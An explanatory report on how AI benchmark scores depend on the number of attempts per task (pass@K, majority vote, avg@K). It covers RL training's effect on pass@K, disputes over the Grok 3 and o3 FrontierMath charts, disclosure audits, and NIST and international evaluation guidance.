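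Training can have opposite effects on problems that the base model solves equally often. The base model behind ProRL solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems that ProRL and DeepScaleR no longer solved after training, more than half of the attempts typically gave the same wrong answer.

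*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation. During training, a model makes only a few attempts at each problem. If its success probability is 1%, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. The model can then commit to a wrong approach before training has rewarded the right one, so the losses should occur on problems the base model rarely solves.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. The argument treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies that it uses on many problems. Suppose that strategy 1 always solves 80 of 100 problems, strategy 2 always solves the other 20, and neither works on the other's problems. Training shifts the model towards strategy 1 because it succeeds more often:

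| | Uses strategy 1 | Uses strategy 2 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 30% | 62% | 99% |
| Trained model | 95% | 5% | 77% | 88% |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success probability on at least one problem. If the hardest problems can also be solved only by strategies with below-average success, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one.

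The conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" depends heavily on these assumptions. Assuming a fixed set of strategies rules out learning a new one, and whether reinforcement learning can do that is the main point in dispute. Liu also shows that the loss disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. AceReason's lead at every K up to 128 fits that case, but the curves could still cross at a larger K.

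### The data that would settle a ranking

Anyone who had the result of every attempt at every task could check most of these disputes. A reader can use the success counts alone to calculate pass@K and pass^K for every K up to M and to run a paired test between two models. Recalculating a majority vote also requires the submitted answers, and checking for the token-limit problem requires the length of each attempt. Liu and Yang both prove that, as K increases, the lead on pass@K can change at most as many times as the two models' sorted lists of success probabilities cross, which is once for models A and B.

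The published attempts are too few to show which model would lead at a much larger K. A model will usually fail all 256 attempts at a problem whether its chance of success per attempt is 0.1% or 0.001%. Over 4,096 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 98% in the first case and only 4% in the second. When Yang used results from 256 attempts to predict the lead at K = 4,096, the margins of error were about ten times the real differences.

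As with averages, adding tasks helps more than adding attempts per task, once each task has enough attempts to cover the K of interest. Yang compared two ways of spending about a million attempts on the DeepScaleR comparison at the 16,000-token limit. With 1,000 problems and 512 attempts per model on each, a strict test would have a 49% chance of detecting that the trained model falls behind. With 4,000 problems and 128 attempts, the chance would be 88%.

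## Writing K into the score: the benchmark@K convention and current disclosure

Anyone with the result of every attempt could recalculate a ranking, but most readers see only one number in a chart or headline. The shortest way to tell them how many attempts per problem went into that number is to attach the count, K, to the benchmark's name. A score on the AIME mathematics contest is written AIME@1 if it uses one attempt per problem and AIME@64 if it uses 64.

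When someone copies a score into another table, the @K suffix stays with it, whereas a footnote about the number of attempts is easily lost. The suffix is also easy to add, because the evaluator always knows K. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, warns that companies may use different values of K for the same benchmark, which can mislead people who compare scores across release posts. A reader who sees AIME@1 next to AIME@64 knows that the comparison is unfair.

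### What "@64" leaves open

The suffix doesn't specify how the evaluator combined the attempts. Take the erratic model from earlier, which has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks. If an evaluator collects 64 attempts per task, any of these scores could carry the label "@64":

| How the evaluator combines 64 attempts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of all attempts (avg@64) | 50% |
| Best whole run | about 62% |
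| Majority vote, one possible wrong answer per task | 50% |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all different | nearly 100% |
| Solved at least once (pass@64) | nearly 100% |
| Solved every time (pass^64) | nearly 0% |

Giving the metric's name along with K, as in "AIME 2025 cons@64", removes most of the ambiguity. A best-of-64 score also needs the name of the selector.

The "@1" label does not include M, the number of attempts collected per task. On a 30-problem contest, averaging 64 runs lowers the highest possible standard deviation of the score from 9.1 points to 1.1.

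It can also be unclear what counts as one attempt. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes companies modifying the benchmark's software so that several agents work in parallel and their consensus is scored as a single run. Counting submissions gives K = 1, while counting the agents' separate tries gives K = 8 or K = 32. Both counts are defensible, so the evaluator has to state which one applies.

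The @ sign is also commonly used for version numbers. In the command for running Terminal-Bench, "terminal-bench@2.0" means version 2.0 of the benchmark. Writing "K=5" or "avg@5" avoids confusing K with a version number.

### The Grok 3 chart

The best-known dispute over mismatched values of K began in February 2025, when xAI launched its Grok 3 models with a chart of AIME 2025 scores. The chart included cons@64, the score from a majority vote of 64 answers, for Grok 3's reasoning models, but only the single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. Grok 3 appeared to lead, but TechCrunch reported that both of its reasoning models scored below o3-mini when each model had one attempt.

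OpenAI employees called the chart misleading because readers couldn't tell from it which model was better under equal conditions. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. But those charts compared OpenAI's own models with one another, so they didn't put a competitor at a disadvantage, and his reply doesn't affect the original objection.

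A majority vote over 64 answers can easily change which of two models scores higher on this kind of test. In DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 models, R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 as pass@1 and 86.7% as cons@64. A vote might have raised o3-mini's score by more or by less than Grok 3's, because the gain depends on how often a model's wrong answers agree.

Labeling the bars AIME@64 and AIME@1 would have exposed the mismatch, but readers would still have lacked o3-mini's cons@64 score. They also wouldn't have known how much computation each model needed for its best score, a gap the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out during the dispute.

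### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's o3 is a harder case, because reporting K would have explained little. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured a score of about 10%.

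Noise can't plausibly account for the gap. OpenAI's score came from an earlier version of the benchmark that may have had only 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290. If the two sets were separate random samples, the difference between the scores would have a new-task standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{180}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{290}}=3.7\ \text{points}$$

so a gap of 15 points is about four standard errors.

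Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more compute or a different set of problems. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for everyday use and speed, so its benchmark results might differ from those shown in December. ARC Prize confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had tested before the launch.

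TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. OpenAI had disclosed the weaker result, but people repeated the 25% figure, and readers who expected that performance from the product were still misled.

Even if both scores had been pass@1, they could still have differed for all the reasons Epoch AI and OpenAI gave. A reader would have needed to know the model version, problem set, scaffold and compute budget to interpret the scores.

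### What companies and leaderboards disclose

Some recent releases give more of this information. *Benchmark decisions*, a tracker run by LLM Reference, lists the setup reported in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 system card for Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 long professional tasks. Anthropic ran the model in the public scaffold mini-SWE-agent and reported the mean reward over five attempts per task. That covers N, M, the scaffold and the method of combining attempts. The same tracker lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash results on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, as pass@1 at maximum reasoning effort. This gives K and the effort setting, but not the number of runs DeepSeek averaged.

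OpenAI reports both one-attempt and four-attempt scores for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which is another useful format. It lets readers choose the score that fits their situation and keeps them from accidentally comparing one model's four attempts with another's single attempt.

Leaderboards can set a rule for everyone. MathArena tests models on new mathematics competitions, collecting four answers to every question and reporting the average (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). It uses the settings each provider recommends, without further tuning, and publishes all the raw answers. Terminal-Bench asked for five attempts per task when it launched version 2.0. Artificial Analysis publishes the number of runs for each benchmark in its index.

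SWE-bench's submission checklist, as it stood in 2025, required entries to be pass@1, meaning that the system could not attempt the same task more than once. This rule fixes K but can't control how many times a developer runs the benchmark before submitting. A developer could privately run it ten times and submit the best run, and the submitted files would still comply with the rule as written. As calculated earlier, picking the best of ten runs adds about 2.3 points to the score at a typical run-to-run standard deviation.

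In footnotes to one model evaluation, NIST warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It also states that its ARC-AGI-2 scores are averages across tasks, which is not how the benchmark's official score is calculated. A label that gave only the benchmark and K would not show these differences in setup and scoring.

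### Settings that can matter more than K

Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, and found that they use different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by a similar amount, so the differences weren't statistically significant.

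The scaffold has a much clearer effect on agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The software interface can also affect scores. The company MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

Even N can differ from what the benchmark's name implies. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on the full set could be from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. That range is wider than many of the improvements companies announce on this benchmark.

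A label can also be wrong by accident. Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies and found that one host did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from an intermediary service, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Other hosts cut answers short before the stated token limit or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment. An evaluator who used only the first host could have unknowingly reported "high effort" for a model that did not run at that setting. The host's name therefore belongs in the record for open-weight models, which many companies serve.

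### The EvalEval audit of 101,955 results

The largest survey of disclosure is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation. It covers 101,955 results from 30 organisations, spanning 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether each combination came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test.

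| Missing information | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of tokens | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan and limits (agent benchmarks only) | 100% |
| At least one required item | 96.5% |

Developers disclosed less about their own models than third parties did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs where the collection had results from both, third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers reported none.

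The audit depends on what its software could collect, and most results came through automatic converters, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. If a company reported the temperature it used in a footnote on page 90 of a PDF, the converter may have missed it. The 0.0% figure for developers may therefore partly reflect how hard the information is to find. Still, hard-to-find information is only somewhat better than none for a reader comparing two scores.

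The missing token limits matter more than the missing temperatures, which users of several recent commercial models can't change anyway.

The audit's list of minimum items doesn't include the number of attempts, so a result could pass the reproducibility check without any record of whether the score came from one run or was the best of twenty. Reuel and colleagues record the metric, such as pass@1 or accuracy, as part of each result's identity, so their format can distinguish a pass@1 score from a pass@5 score. But pass@1 doesn't specify M. Adding M to the minimum list would fix this and take evaluators little effort.

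Independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, the results came only from the developer or only from third parties. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Sampling noise could explain some of these differences, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't allow for noise. If it means five percentage points, two single runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, typical of a 30-problem contest, would exceed it about half the time even with identical settings. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they would exceed it only about 2% of the time. Without M and N for each score, readers can't tell a real disagreement from sampling noise.

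*Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes the shared data format that supplied the audit's results, examines such disagreements more closely. Its developers reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared the results with the official ones question by question. Some mismatches came from randomness in the answers, and others from different sets of questions or from empty and truncated answers. When the official record lacked details of how the model had been served, the developers could locate a discrepancy but not always explain it.

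### Guidance from NIST and its partners

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The guide covers how to choose and run benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results.

The draft treats the number of attempts per task as one setting among many, mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton researchers, including several who developed the reliability measures described earlier, disagree in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is. They also ask NIST to recommend publishing how much each task's results vary between runs, in addition to the averages and task-level results the draft already suggests.

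Their argument is strong for agents that will act unsupervised. Requiring repeated runs for every benchmark would be expensive, and a second run of a 6,000-question test adds little precision to the score. Rerunning a random sample of the tasks would often be enough to estimate how consistent the model is.

NIST also works with government bodies from nine other members of an international network on AI measurement, which published a preliminary list of agreed practices in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The fuller guide, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It is aimed at independent evaluators and comes closest to an official answer to the ambiguity of "@64". It advises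 them to document the metric, how they combined attempts at each item (for example, pass@K, a majority vote or the mean), the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, the host and a measure of uncertainty.

The July guide also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to improve a model's performance do so on separate tasks from those used for the final score. This prevents them from choosing the prompt that happened to score best on the reported tasks, but it makes the score less precise. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves only 100 to 150 tasks for the final test, which raises the highest possible run-to-run standard deviation from 2.2 points to between 4.1 and 5.0. On a 30-problem contest, it would leave six to nine problems. Small benchmarks need a different solution,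 such as tuning on an earlier year's contest.

The guide also describes preregistration, in which evaluators settle their plans and draft their report before they start testing the model. Even when scores must be labelled correctly, someone who has collected 64 attempts per task can calculate every score in the table above and publish the most flattering one. With preregistration, evaluators would commit to K and the metric before they knew which choice looked best. In the EvalEval audit, none of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan.

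### A complete label

The example below uses MathArena's score for GPT-5 on the 2025 Carnegie Mellon Informatics and Mathematics Competition (CMIMC) to show how much of a full label an evaluator can already fill in. The uncertainty row is calculated from the published score and the numbers of tasks and attempts. The other rows come from Balunovic and colleagues, except the note on the model's release date.

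| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 90.0% |
| Model | GPT-5, released after the competition |
| Tasks (N) | 40 final-answer problems |
| Attempts collected per task (M) | 4 |
| Attempts counted by the metric (K) | 1 |
| How the attempts were combined | Average of all 160 |
| Who or what selected the answer | No selection |
| Grading | Automatic parser, with a language model as a check and people to settle disagreements |
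| Budget and settings | High reasoning effort, provider's recommended settings |
| Cost | $4.83 per run, averaged over four competitions |
| Uncertainty | Fixed-task standard error at most 2.4 points; new-task standard error 2.4 to 4.7 points |

Calling this result "CMIMC@4" would wrongly suggest that the model had four chances at each problem. A short and accurate label is "CMIMC 2025, pass@1 = 90.0% (average of 4 runs)".

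The uncertainty is a range because the average alone doesn't reveal how consistent the model was. If GPT-5 had the same 90% chance on every problem, both standard errors would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{160}}=2.4\ \text{points}$$

If it always solved 36 problems and never solved the other four, the fixed-task standard error would be zero and the new-task standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{40}}=4.7\ \text{points}$$

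MathArena calculates its score intervals by treating all 160 answers as independent, which is the pooling mistake described earlier. But because it publishes the individual answers, anyone can replace the ranges in the label with exact estimates.

The release date matters because GPT-5 came out after the competition, so its developers could have trained it on the problems. Standard errors do not account for that possibility. The cost entry is only approximate for this contest because it is an average over CMIMC and three other contests.

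Labels like this let readers judge a comparison that would be misleading from the scores alone. Grok 4 Fast scored 85.6% on the same 40 problems, 4.4 points below GPT-5. It cost an average of $0.18 per run, while GPT-5 cost about 27 times as much. The fixed-task standard error of the difference could be as high as 3.7 points, so the two averages don't establish that GPT-5 was better, even on these problems.
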